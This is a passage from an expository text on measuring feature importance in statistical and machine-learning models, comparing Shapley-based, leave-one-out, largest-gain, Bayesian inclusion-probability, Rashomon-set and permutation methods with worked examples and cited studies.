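A and B overlap by 0.36, and the rule takes half of that from each. This equal split is the main judgement in the calculation, since it follows from the axioms and nothing in the data requires it.

Huettner and Sunder prefer Young's axioms, which keep efficiency and symmetry but replace the other two with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature's gain for every subset is at least as large in one table as in another, its importance in the first table must be at least as high as in the second. Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies these three axioms. They may be easier to accept, because it's hard to see why an account of one table should depend on what happens when we add two tables.

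Monotonicity applies to the 0.232 that A receives, but not to A's 41% share of the total. If every feature improves and C improves most, A's share can fall even though A has become more useful. Anyone comparing two datasets should therefore report the amounts as well as the percentages.

The uniqueness theorem applies only once the table exists. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list many ways to apply the Shapley value to a model. One is retraining on subsets to divide up R². Most of the others explain single predictions, which a later section covers. They found that the methods for single predictions give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Subset training has a milder form of this problem, because replacing R² with AUC, or one learner with another, produces a different table, and the axioms don't determine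 which table to use.

### Why should importance add up?

LOCO importance and single-feature importance both satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity, but not efficiency. In the example, efficiency requires the scores to add up to 0.57, the full model's score. The LOCO scores add up to 0.22 and the single-feature scores to 0.88. Even averaging each feature's gains with equal weight on every subset gives a total of 0.58. The axiomatic argument for Shapley importance over these alternatives therefore depends entirely on efficiency.

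Verdinelli and Wasserman criticize this axiom because they see no reason to expect importance to be additive, particularly when features interact. The two coins from the previous section, which predict the outcome only together, illustrate the problem. The Shapley formula gives each coin 0.5, even though adding a coin to a model produces either no gain or the full gain.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe the Shapley values as an additive approximation to the whole table, obtained by a weighted regression whose weights they call non-intuitive. The values for A and B add up to 0.438, close to the 0.42 that a model with both features reaches. But the values for A and C add up to 0.363, while a model with those two features reaches 0.55. Someone choosing which features to measure should look up the score in the table, because a sum of Shapley values can be far off.

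Huettner and Sunder treat efficiency as a statement of the task, which is to divide the full model's score among the features, so the parts have to add up to that score. Grömping (2007) considers proper decomposition indispensable and notes that statisticians' clients often ask for one. This reply is convincing if someone wants to divide R², but it isn't a reason to want that, and a hospital deciding whether to drop a test has no use for such a division.

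d'Eon and Larson ran two crowdsourced experiments in which people divided rewards among the players of cooperative games. Their choices were very consistent but gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what each player could achieve alone. This is evidence against calling the axioms a summary of ordinary ideas of fairness. It matters less for feature importance, because there is no need to be fair to a feature such as a blood test.

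### Does a value of 7.2 mean anything?

Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the meaning comes from the measure of fit, so the question has a better answer for some measures than for others. R² in a linear regression, for example, provides a clear scale.

For other kinds of regression they recommend a generalisation called the Kullback–Leibler R², which also runs from zero for a model with no features to one for a perfect fit. In their analysis of how many times people visited a doctor, the full model reached 0.221, and the feature recording reduced activity accounted for 0.125 of that, more than half. This feature therefore matters most, though the model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

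They also show what happens without a fixed scale. They modelled the number of car insurance claims among drivers with at least one claim, and first divided the log-likelihood, a common measure of fit with no natural zero or maximum, among the features. The type of car received 2.92, the highest value of any feature. On the Kullback–Leibler scale it received only 0.0103, and all 13 features together reached 0.034, so a value of 2.92 can look more substantial than it is. Verdinelli and Wasserman's complaint is justified for a number like 2.92, but much less so for 0.0103.

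Even on a good scale, the value is still an average over orders of adding features that nobody may ever follow. "A adds 0.232 on average" has a clear meaning, but it is useful only to someone who cares about the average. A clinic can't use it to work out what it would lose without A.

### Should poor models count?

The usefulness of the average depends on the subsets in it, and Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of them make poor models. The weights strengthen this objection, because each subset size gets the same total weight, however many subsets it has. With twenty features, a feature's gain over no features gets one-twentieth of the weight, as does its gain over all 19 others. Its gains over the 92,378 subsets of nine other features get one-twentieth in total. About half of the weight therefore goes to models with fewer than half of the features, which few people would use if they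 had the rest.

Defenders reply that a feature's usefulness in small models is part of what importance means. According to Grömping's 2015 review, Budescu, as well as Johnson and LeBreton, held that a good measure should reflect what a feature contributes alone, what it adds to all the others and what it adds to the subsets in between. This view makes most sense when nobody knows which other features will be available. A hospital planning a new database might want tests that help alongside many different sets of other measurements, while one with a settled set of measurements can use LOCO.

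Barry Feldman argued that a feature with a coefficient of zero in the full regression is spurious and should receive no importance. Shapley importance can still give it a share, because it may help in smaller models. Feldman still averaged over orders, but gave more weight to those in which the strongest features come early. The weight of an order is proportional to the product of 1/(score still missing) after each feature except the last. For the order A, C, B in the example, 0.17 is missing after A and 0.02 after C, which gives this order 47% of the total weight.

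With Feldman's weights, A gets 0.305, B gets 0.128 and C gets 0.136. These also add up to 0.57, but now C ranks above B. Huettner and Sunder object that Feldman's rule violates monotonicity.

Grömping (2007) offers a causal argument against always requiring zero. A cause that acts only through other features has a coefficient of zero once those are in the regression, as in the chain of causes described earlier, but so does a feature that is merely an effect of one of the others and has no influence on the outcome. Both situations can lead to the same regression, so we can't tell them apart from the coefficient. Grömping sees the more even shares from equal weights as a reasonable precaution when the causal structure is unknown. However, equal weights can also give credit to a feature that has no influence on the outcome.

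Huettner and Sunder acknowledge that the Shapley value doesn't identify causes when features are correlated, and that it assumes all the smaller models provide useful information. In a 2015 review, Grömping finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures, including those from game theory, but still recommends equal-weight averaging as one of the best existing practices for a rough assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

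Verdinelli and Wasserman don't recommend Shapley values for general use, but they think the real benefit of these values is in exploring smaller models. They also think the weights can be changed to suit the purpose. As a proof of concept, they give more weight to subsets that predict well and whose features depend little on the feature in question. The resulting average generally no longer satisfies efficiency, so the choice of weights needs a justification other than Shapley's theorem.

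## Importance from the largest gain, or only from models that predict well

In the example, A adds 0.45 to a model that has only C, but 0.04 to a model that has only B, and Shapley importance includes both gains in its average. Some researchers think the 0.04 shouldn't count against A, because it shows only that B carries the same information, so they score a feature by the most it adds to any subset. Others object that most subsets make poor models, so they count a model only if it fits the data well, or weight it by how well it fits.

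### The largest gain

Largest-gain importance is

I(j) = max over S of [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where S runs over every subset that lacks j. For the example, the gains are:

| | Added to nothing | Added to one other feature | Added to both others | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.04 (B), 0.45 (C) | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.02 (A), 0.42 (C) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 (A), 0.14 (B) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

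The subset to which a feature adds the most can also be informative. A and B both add the most to C, so a scientist might look into how they combine with it. A feature's score is always at least as high as its LOCO, single-feature and Shapley importance, and the scores usually add up to more than the full model's R². Here they add up to 1.02, while the full model's R² is 0.57, so they can't be used to divide up R².

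Catav and colleagues derive this measure from three axioms:

1. Marginal contribution: a feature's importance is at least what it adds to all the other features, which is its LOCO importance.
2. Elimination: taking other features out of the analysis can't raise a feature's importance.
3. Minimalism: among all the measures that satisfy the first two axioms, use the one that gives the lowest scores.

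The proof starts by removing B from the analysis, which leaves only A and C. A's LOCO importance is now 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so by the first axiom its importance in this smaller analysis is at least 0.45. By the second axiom, its importance in the full analysis is at least as high. The same argument works for any subset, so a feature's importance must be at least its largest gain. The largest gain satisfies both axioms, so the third axiom, minimalism, selects it. Without the third axiom, twice the largest gain would also qualify.

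Elimination is the most debatable axiom. The argument for it is that a feature may be useful only in combination with others, as each of the two coins was, but a useful feature doesn't become less informative when another is measured. Shapley importance violates the axiom. A's Shapley importance is 0.425 when the analysis includes only A and C, and adding B lowers it to 0.232. Someone who thinks A and B should share the credit for their common information will accept that drop and reject the axiom.

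The theory also assumes that adding a feature never lowers the score, which can fail with trained models.

### Copies of a feature

If an exact copy of A is added to the example, A and its copy both get 0.45, and the scores of B and C stay the same. Catav and colleagues prove this in general and call it duplication invariance. They compare this with Shapley importance on an example with three independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be yes as no. The outcome is yes if the first feature is yes and at least one of the other two is. They measure v(S) by mutual information, the number of bits of information the features in S provide about the outcome. The Shapley importances are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After they add three copies of the first feature, its importance falls to 0.15, while the other two rise to 0.18 and rank above it. The largest gains are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, with or without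 the copies.

This matters when the number of measurements depends on what a scientist suspects. Someone who believes that a certain mechanism causes a disease may measure many proteins related to it, and Shapley importance would then give each protein a low score simply because so many related ones were measured.

Catav and colleagues also tested the measures on data from 571 breast cancer patients, using 50 genes to predict which of four subtypes each patient had. They compared each measure's ranking with what biologists already knew about the genes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the top three genes, largest-gain importance scored 1.00, Shapley importance 0.77 and LOCO 0.30. They then added three copies of the top gene. In the Shapley ranking, that gene lost first place to the one previously ranked third, while the top of the largest-gain ranking didn't change.

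However, single-feature importance also scored 1.00 for the top three genes, and the copies didn't affect its ranking. Single-feature importance takes 50 models, whereas the largest-gain scores came from 32,768 random orders of the features. Catav and colleagues infer that the genes in this dataset don't interact much. The experiment is good evidence against LOCO and Shapley importance for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the largest gain is worth the extra work.

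### Credit for unrelated features

A feature can improve a model's predictions without being related to the outcome. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes an imaginary study of cancer in which smokers chew more gum and doctors recommend gum for earaches, which have nothing to do with cancer. Among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to smoke, so adding earaches to a model that already includes gum improves its predictions. Statisticians call a variable like gum, which has two separate causes, a collider.

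Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, simulated this situation. The outcome is a hidden variable H plus a little noise. The feature X₂ is independent of the outcome, and X₃ is X₂ + H. X₃ alone can predict only about 9% of the outcome's variance, because most of its variation comes from X₂. A model with both features can subtract X₂ from X₃ to recover H and predict about 92%. X₂ therefore has a largest gain of about 0.83, although its score alone is zero. The simulation also includes X₁, which is closely related to X₂, and X₄, which is an effect of the outcome. Largest-gain importance gave more than half of the total to X₁ and X₂, which are both unrelated to the outcome.

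Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. X₂ does improve predictions when X₃ is available, and LOCO and Shapley importance would also give it some credit. The maximum is the most vulnerable to this problem, because one subset is enough to give a feature a high score. This is a serious weakness because Catav and colleagues intended the measure for scientists studying a disease.

Janssen and colleagues want a feature to have positive importance exactly when it causes the outcome, is an effect of it or shares a cause with it. Their alternative, ultra-marginal feature importance, works as follows:

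1. Choose a feature j.
2. Transform the other features so that they no longer carry any information about j. One method is to predict each of them from j with a linear regression and keep only the errors.
3. Train one model on the transformed features and another on the transformed features plus j.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.

For X₂, the second step turns X₃ into H. The first model can already predict the outcome from H, so X₂ adds nothing. If the other features include an exact copy of j, the same step removes the copy's information, so j keeps its full credit. The method needs only two models per feature, but their inputs are new variables, so the scores can't be found in the table of subsets.

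In the simulation, this method gave X₁ and X₂ almost no importance. Janssen and colleagues also repeated the breast cancer test after shuffling the values of 40 genes among the patients, so that only the ten genes known to matter kept a real connection to the disease. The largest gain was too slow to compute exactly, so they used an approximation that considers only small subsets. Over 200 runs, its median score was above zero for all 40 shuffled genes. With linear regression in the second step, the new method's median was exactly zero for 39 of them. Shuffled genes can't be linked to the outcome through a collider, so noise probably explains their positive scores. The largest of many noisy gains will usually be positive, even if every true gain is zero.

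The new method has its own weaknesses. Its scores varied much more between runs, and it works only as well as its second step. Neither of the two techniques Janssen and colleagues tried could remove the shared information from a hydrology dataset whose features were more strongly related.

### Why the largest gain can't be averaged over cases

One might expect a feature's importance in a dataset to be the average of its importance for the individual cases. Harel and colleagues prove that this is incompatible with the three axioms behind the largest gain. They require two kinds of consistency: a subset's score for the whole dataset must be the average of its scores for the cases, and a feature's importance must average in the same way. Their proof uses an example with two cases and two features, here called F and G:

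| Features | Score, case 1 | Score, case 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F, G | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Measured by its largest gain, F has an importance of 1 in the first case, where it helps on top of G, and 1 in the second, where it helps alone. When the scores are averaged over both cases, F adds 0.5 alone and 0.5 on top of G, so its importance drops to 0.5. This happens because the largest gain can come from a different subset in each case, and the maximum of an average can be lower than the average of the maxima. Shapley importance avoids this problem because it is linear, so F gets 0.5 in each case and 0.5 overall.

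A second theorem in the same work concerns using the Shapley value to explain models. It assumes that each feature should be as important to a model that predicts perfectly as it is in the data. In the earlier case of two identical features that each determine the outcome, one perfect model can ignore the first feature and another can ignore the second. A feature has zero importance to a model that ignores it, so the assumption implies that both features have zero importance in the data.

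These theorems are less damaging than the title *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* suggests. A researcher who only wants to rank genes for a whole population doesn't need scores that average over patients. The second theorem is a good reason to drop the assumption that a perfect model must rely on the same features as the data. That assumption equates population importance with fitted-model importance.

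### Two million regressions

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. They had proposed more explanatory variables than there were countries, and a variable that seemed to matter in one regression often stopped mattering when they added another.

Edward Leamer's answer was extreme bounds analysis. The analyst runs many regressions, each containing the variable of interest and a different combination of the others. Each regression gives a range for the variable's coefficient, from two standard errors below the estimate to two above. If the lowest end of these ranges is negative and the highest is positive, the variable is "fragile". Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a version of this test to growth in 1992 and found that very few or no variables passed.

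Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, argued that the test was too strict, since anyone who runs enough regressions will eventually find one in which the sign changes. He proposed looking at all the estimates instead of just the two extremes. The paper was published as "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions".

He collected 62 variables and kept three of them in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment, all measured in 1960. He tested each of the other 59 variables with every possible trio from the remaining 58, which made 30,856 regressions per variable and about 1.8 million in total. Running them all again with the investment rate as a fourth fixed variable roughly doubled that number. He chose trios partly to limit computing time. Dropping the fixed variables and using combinations of six would have required 3.9 billion regressions, which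 would have taken about four years on his computer.

For each regression, he calculated how much of the coefficient's estimated distribution lay on each side of zero. He then averaged these shares across regressions, giving more weight to those that fitted better, and reported the larger of the two averages. He counted a variable as strongly related to growth if this average was above 0.95.

Of the 59 variables, 58 failed the extreme bounds test, and 21 passed the new one. Investment in equipment failed the extreme bounds test even though its coefficient was significantly different from zero in 99.97% of the regressions. A country's area, which was significant in 0.02%, also failed. The only variable that passed both tests was the share of the population that was Confucian, which mostly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

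The new test is fairly lenient, since it reports whichever side of zero is larger. In a single regression, an irrelevant variable would score above 0.95 about one time in ten. The weights can also be misleading. The number of revolutions and coups was significant in only 2.8% of its regressions but scored 0.995, because a few regressions that fitted well received nearly all the weight. With equal weights it scored 0.696, and three other variables also fell below 0.95. Sala-i-Martin acknowledged that a regression may fit well for a bad reason, such as growth affecting one of its variables rather than the reverse.

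### The probability that a feature belongs in the model

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, replaced this scheme with a form of Bayesian model averaging. Extreme bounds analysis, they wrote, gives every regression a veto "no matter how well or poorly fitting". Their method gives each regression a probability instead. It starts from a prior probability P(M) for each model M, meaning its probability before anyone has seen the data, and updates it roughly as follows:

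P(M | data) is proportional to P(M) × n^(−k/2) × SSE^(−n/2),

where n is the number of cases, k is the number of features in the model and SSE is the sum of its squared errors on the data used to fit it. The last factor rewards a good fit. The middle one penalises each additional feature, and without it larger models would have an unfair advantage, because adding a feature never makes the fit worse. The 1997 study had avoided this problem by giving every regression the same number of variables.

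A feature's posterior inclusion probability is the total probability of the models that contain it:

PIP(j) = Σ P(M | data), summed over all models M that include j.

Suppose the scores for A, B and C come from linear regressions fitted to 50 cases, and all eight models have the same prior probability. The sum of squared errors is proportional to 1 − R². Adding B to A and C reduces that from 0.45 to 0.43, which multiplies the weight by (0.45/0.43)²⁵, or 3.1. The penalty for one more feature divides it by √50, or 7.1, so the model with all three features gets 0.44 times the weight of the model with A and C. The same calculation for every model gives these probabilities:

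| Model | R² | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| A, B, C | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| B, C | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| the other five together | | 0.006 |

The inclusion probability is 0.99 for C, 0.88 for A and 0.39 for B. This ranking matches the one from LOCO, because the models that predict well are the largest ones and the model with A and C.

In the growth data, Sala-i-Martin and colleagues found that 18 of 67 variables were significantly related to growth. The evidence was strongest for the relative price of investment, primary school enrolment and initial income. They allowed models of every size and didn't require any variable to be in every model.

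An inclusion probability measures how strongly the data support including a feature, not how much difference the feature makes. If the example had 1,000 cases and the same R² values, all three features would have inclusion probabilities above 0.999, even though adding B to the other two would still raise R² by only 0.02.

Redundant features also split the inclusion probability between them. In the example with 50 cases, it is practically certain that the model needs A or B, but B's inclusion probability is only 0.39. If A and B were exact copies, each would have a probability of about 0.53, and with three copies each would have about 0.38. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026) explains that researchers conventionally call a variable robust if its probability is above 0.5. None of the three copies would meet that threshold, even though one of them certainly belongs in the model. *An interpretable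 semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (2026), a study of a blood cancer, gives the same warning about genes and interprets the probability as evidence that a gene contributes given the other predictors and the model.

Some analysts use a dilution prior, which gives models with strongly correlated features a lower prior probability. *Optimal Inflation Rate* uses one and calls it the recommended default for such data. A dilution prior solves a different problem, which is that many nearly identical models can together take up too much of the total probability. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) considers a version that lowers the prior probability of each copy of a feature as the number of copies grows. This treats the copies roughly as one feature, but makes each copy even less likely to reach 0.5.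 A better remedy is to add up the probabilities of all models that contain at least one copy, though the analyst has to know which features belong together.

### All the models that are nearly as good

A third approach uses every model that predicts almost as well as the best one. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set. In the example, the models within 0.06 of the full model's R² are {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. C is in all of them, while A and B can replace each other. The choice of tolerance is partly arbitrary, but lowering it to 0.03 excludes {B, C} and makes A seem indispensable too.

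Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much each of these models relies on a feature instead of checking whether the model contains it. They scramble the feature's values (a later section covers scrambling) and divide the model's new error by its original error, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. They report the lowest and highest ratios among models of a chosen type whose error is within ε of a reference model's.

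If the lowest ratio in this range is well above 1, every good model of that type needs the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. Redundant features have a wide range, since one good model may ignore a feature that another depends on. A pure noise feature has a range close to 1 throughout, so the range can be used to distinguish redundant features from noise, which LOCO can't do.

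Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they studied models that predict its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

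A range of importance scores doesn't show which scores are typical. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) compute Shapley-based scores for a sample of good models and show their distribution. They used 21 variables to predict deaths within 24 hours in intensive care, and drew 350 logistic regressions whose error was at most 5% above the lowest. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, ranked 13th on average but was among the top seven in 19 of the models. A hospital could therefore rely on creatinine without losing much accuracy. But 19 out of 350 isn't a probability, because it depends on how the researchers drew the sample.

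The set of near-optimal models can also change when the data change. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that earlier summaries of this kind were unstable under small changes to the data, and addresses this by repeating the analysis on resampled datasets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) comes closer to subset training by removing one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the good trees become. It compares the feature rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000, scoring agreement from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On a banking dataset, agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 0.71 and 0.89. A ranking from one good model can therefore be badly misleading, though a moderate number of good models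 may be enough.

The results also depend on which types of model the analyst considers. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds sets of near-optimal models from several types and compares them with a set that contains only decision trees. For a feature describing prior offences, most of the trees had a scaled importance near zero or near one, while many models in the mixed set had values between 0.25 and 0.6. An analyst who considered only trees would think that good models either ignore this feature or depend on it almost entirely.

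## Importance in one trained model, without retraining

Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant because its model predicts a default, and the applicant wants to know which details on the form led to that prediction. Retraining the model without one of those details can't show this, because the bank didn't use the retrained model to score the application. Chen, Janizek and colleagues use this case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) to argue that most explanations should describe the model itself.

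The case against retraining is strongest when a model has learned something false. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) trained a neural network on a dataset whose features had nothing to do with the outcome. The network learned chance patterns, and its predictions were right half the time, no better than guessing. Scores from models retrained on each subset of features would be close to zero, which correctly describes the data. But the network's predictions still changed with the features, and anyone affected by them would want to know how. Štrumbelj and Kononenko hold that an explanation should show what a model has learned, whether or not it is true.

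### From retraining to averaging

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used retraining a year earlier, in work with Robnik-Šikonja. To explain a single prediction, they trained a separate classifier on each subset of the features. A subset's value was its classifier's prediction for that case minus the prediction of a classifier with no features. They divided the value of the full set among the features in a way they later recognised as the Shapley value.

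They looked at every subset because methods that hide one feature at a time can fail on very simple problems. For example, an OR expression equals 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. In "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result certain to be 1, so a method that hides one value at a time assigns no importance to either.

The 2010 method keeps the trained model. It hides a value by averaging the model's predictions over everything that value could have been, with equal weights. For 1 OR 1 this gives:

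- With both values hidden, three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the average prediction is 3/4.
- With either value known to be 1, the prediction is 1, a rise of 1/4.
- With both known, the prediction is also 1, so the rise is again 1/4.

The two separate rises add up to 1/2, which is 1/4 more than the joint rise. Subtracting half of this excess from each rise gives each value a contribution of 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Retraining on the four possible combinations would give the same predictions and the same result.

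With many features there are too many combinations to average, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko take random samples. For each one, they draw a random order of the features and a random row of values. In that row, they replace the values of the features that come before the feature of interest with those of the case they want to explain. Then they run the model twice, once with the case's own value for the feature of interest and once with the random value, and record the difference between the outputs. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true contribution, however many features there are. In their tests, 10,000 were enough to come very close.

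The methods in this section drop retraining because it requires the learning algorithm and the original training set. Outsiders who want to examine a commercial model often have neither, but they may be able to feed it inputs and record the outputs.

### Removing a feature from a fixed model

The oldest of the three best-known methods is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests:

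1. Measure the trained model's error on a dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the cases, so that each case keeps its other values but gets another case's value of j.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

In a linear regression where feature j has coefficient β, shuffling feature j changes each prediction by β times the difference between two unrelated values of the feature. The average square of that difference is twice the feature's variance, so permutation importance is 2β² times the variance. Hooker and Mentch prove this for least-squares regressions in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019).

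SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, explains a model's prediction for one case at a time. For each subset of features, it keeps the case's own values for those features, fills in the others with values from other cases, and averages the model's predictions over the filled-in rows. The Shapley formula then combines these averages, one per subset, into one number per feature. The numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

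SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) explains a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. It fills in missing values in the same way and averages the predictions for each case, but then compares the averages with the actual outcomes. A subset's score is how much its features reduce the error, and the Shapley formula again divides the total among the features.

Covert and colleagues describe these and other methods, 26 in all, by three choices: how the method removes features, what behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises the results for each feature. The retraining methods fit the same scheme:

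| Method | How it removes features | What it explains | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO importance | trains a new model | error on a dataset | removes one feature |
| Permutation importance | shuffles values among cases | error on a dataset | removes one feature |
| Shapley importance | trains new models | error on a dataset | Shapley value |
| SAGE | averages over values from other cases | error on a dataset | Shapley value |
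| Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2009 | trains new models | one prediction | Shapley value |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010 | averages over all possible values equally | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SHAP | averages over values from other cases | one prediction | Shapley value |

Permutation importance and LOCO importance differ only in how they remove features, as do SAGE and Shapley importance, so comparing either pair shows what retraining changes. SHAP and LOCO importance differ in all three choices, so the different rankings Zhang and Liao found when they compared them on their computing jobs can't be attributed to retraining alone.

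### When averaging and retraining agree

Marginal averaging fills in missing values from any case in the data, while conditional averaging uses only cases that match the current one on the features in S. If S contains only age and the patient is 80, marginal averaging may use a 20-year-old's blood pressure, but conditional averaging uses only the blood pressures of other 80-year-olds.

Conditional averaging gives the same predictions as retraining if every model is the best possible one. As in the derivation for LOCO importance, the best predictor under squared error is the average outcome among matching cases. It is f(x) = E[Y | X = x] with all the features and E[Y | X_S = x_S] with only those in S. We can compute the second average in two steps, by first averaging the outcome within each group of cases that match on every feature, and then averaging over the groups. The first step gives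 f, so

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[Y | X_S = x_S].

Conditional averaging computes the left side, and the right side is the retrained model's prediction. The same holds for a classifier that gives the true probability of each class.

Marginal averaging also requires the features to be independent. In the OR example, suppose each value is 1 half the time but the two are equal in 90% of cases. When the first value is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.1, so a model retrained on the first value alone predicts 0.1. Conditional averaging also gives 0.1. Marginal averaging fills in a 1 for the second value half the time, so it gives 0.5.

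Covert and colleagues prove that only conditional averaging removes features from a fixed model in a way that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. Conditional averaging is difficult because a dataset may contain few or no cases that match on several features, so the standard SHAP software uses marginal averaging by default. Covert and colleagues expect separately trained models to approximate conditional averaging best, since each has a fairly simple task, but training them isn't feasible with many features. On this view, retraining is a good way to implement SHAP and SAGE as they were originally defined, provided the trained models are close to the best possible.

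### A model that ignores one of two copies

Return to the case of two identical features, and suppose that both equal the outcome, which has a variance of 1. A trained model outputs the first copy and ignores the second. The methods give these scores:

| Method | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO importance | 0 | 0 |
| Single-feature importance | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley importance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
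| SAGE, conditional averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, marginal averaging | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |

The retraining methods can't distinguish between the copies, and neither can SAGE with conditional averaging, even though it never changes the model. Only the two methods that fill in values from unrelated cases show that the model doesn't use the second copy.

No method can avoid this trade-off. Because the copies are always equal, a model that outputs the first copy and a model that outputs the second make the same prediction for every case that can occur. A method that runs the model only on realistic cases must therefore explain both models in the same way. To tell them apart, a method has to use a case in which the copies differ, and no such case exists in the population.

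### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit, but conditional averaging gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi think a feature that the model ignores should get zero credit. Chen and colleagues think such credit can be useful, for instance to find out whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

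They recommend choosing between the two according to the purpose, and give an experiment for each. The first used a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and set the top ten to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features using marginal averaging. The experiment illustrates what marginal averaging is good for, but its result nearly follows from the definition. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when someone sets the feature to the average.

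In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these activities plus noise. They fitted a lasso, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 than marginal averaging did. They then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. With the elastic net, marginal averaging did about as well as conditional averaging had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

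Someone who wants to know about genes can therefore change the learner instead of the explanation method, but the loan applicant can't, because the bank has already chosen the model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that explain single predictions and concludes that none is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report how they defined a feature's absence. That would help readers, who can't tell from the word "SHAP" alone which kind of averaging a researcher used.

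### Judging cases that never occur

Defenders of retraining reply that shuffling a feature makes a model predict on cases unlike any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate to these cases, and its errors on them count towards the importance of pregnancy status. A later version of their paper, from 2021 and with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

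They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, whose true coefficients they knew. The first five features each had a coefficient of 1, and the ninth had 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. Then they gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, these two ranked above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth as well. The ranking for linear models didn't change, because a linear model keeps the same slope where there are no data.

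A smaller simulation shows what goes wrong in the random forest. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Almost all cases have two high values or two low ones. Shuffling x₂ creates many cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, where the forest has hardly any training data. Some trees split on x₁ and predict a high outcome for such a case. Others split on x₂, which worked nearly as well in training, and predict a low one. The forest's prediction therefore changes with x₂, which makes x₂ appear important. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions for such cases vary widely from one trained network to another.

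Hooker and Mentch compared permutation importance with four alternatives. One drops the feature and retrains, one shuffles it and retrains, one draws new values of the feature that fit the case's other values, and one combines such draws with retraining. All four ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and gave the two correlated features less importance. In a linear model, the loss from dropping a feature is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this loss to 19% of what it would be without correlation, but doesn't change permutation importance.

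Whether to retrain also matters with real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature seemed important when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. An analyst who used the ranking without retraining to choose features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

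The forest does respond to x₂ in those empty regions, so permutation importance describes it correctly. This matters to someone who expects unusual inputs, such as data-entry errors or patients from a different population, but much less to a hospital that wants to know which features make its predictions accurate for the patients it treats.

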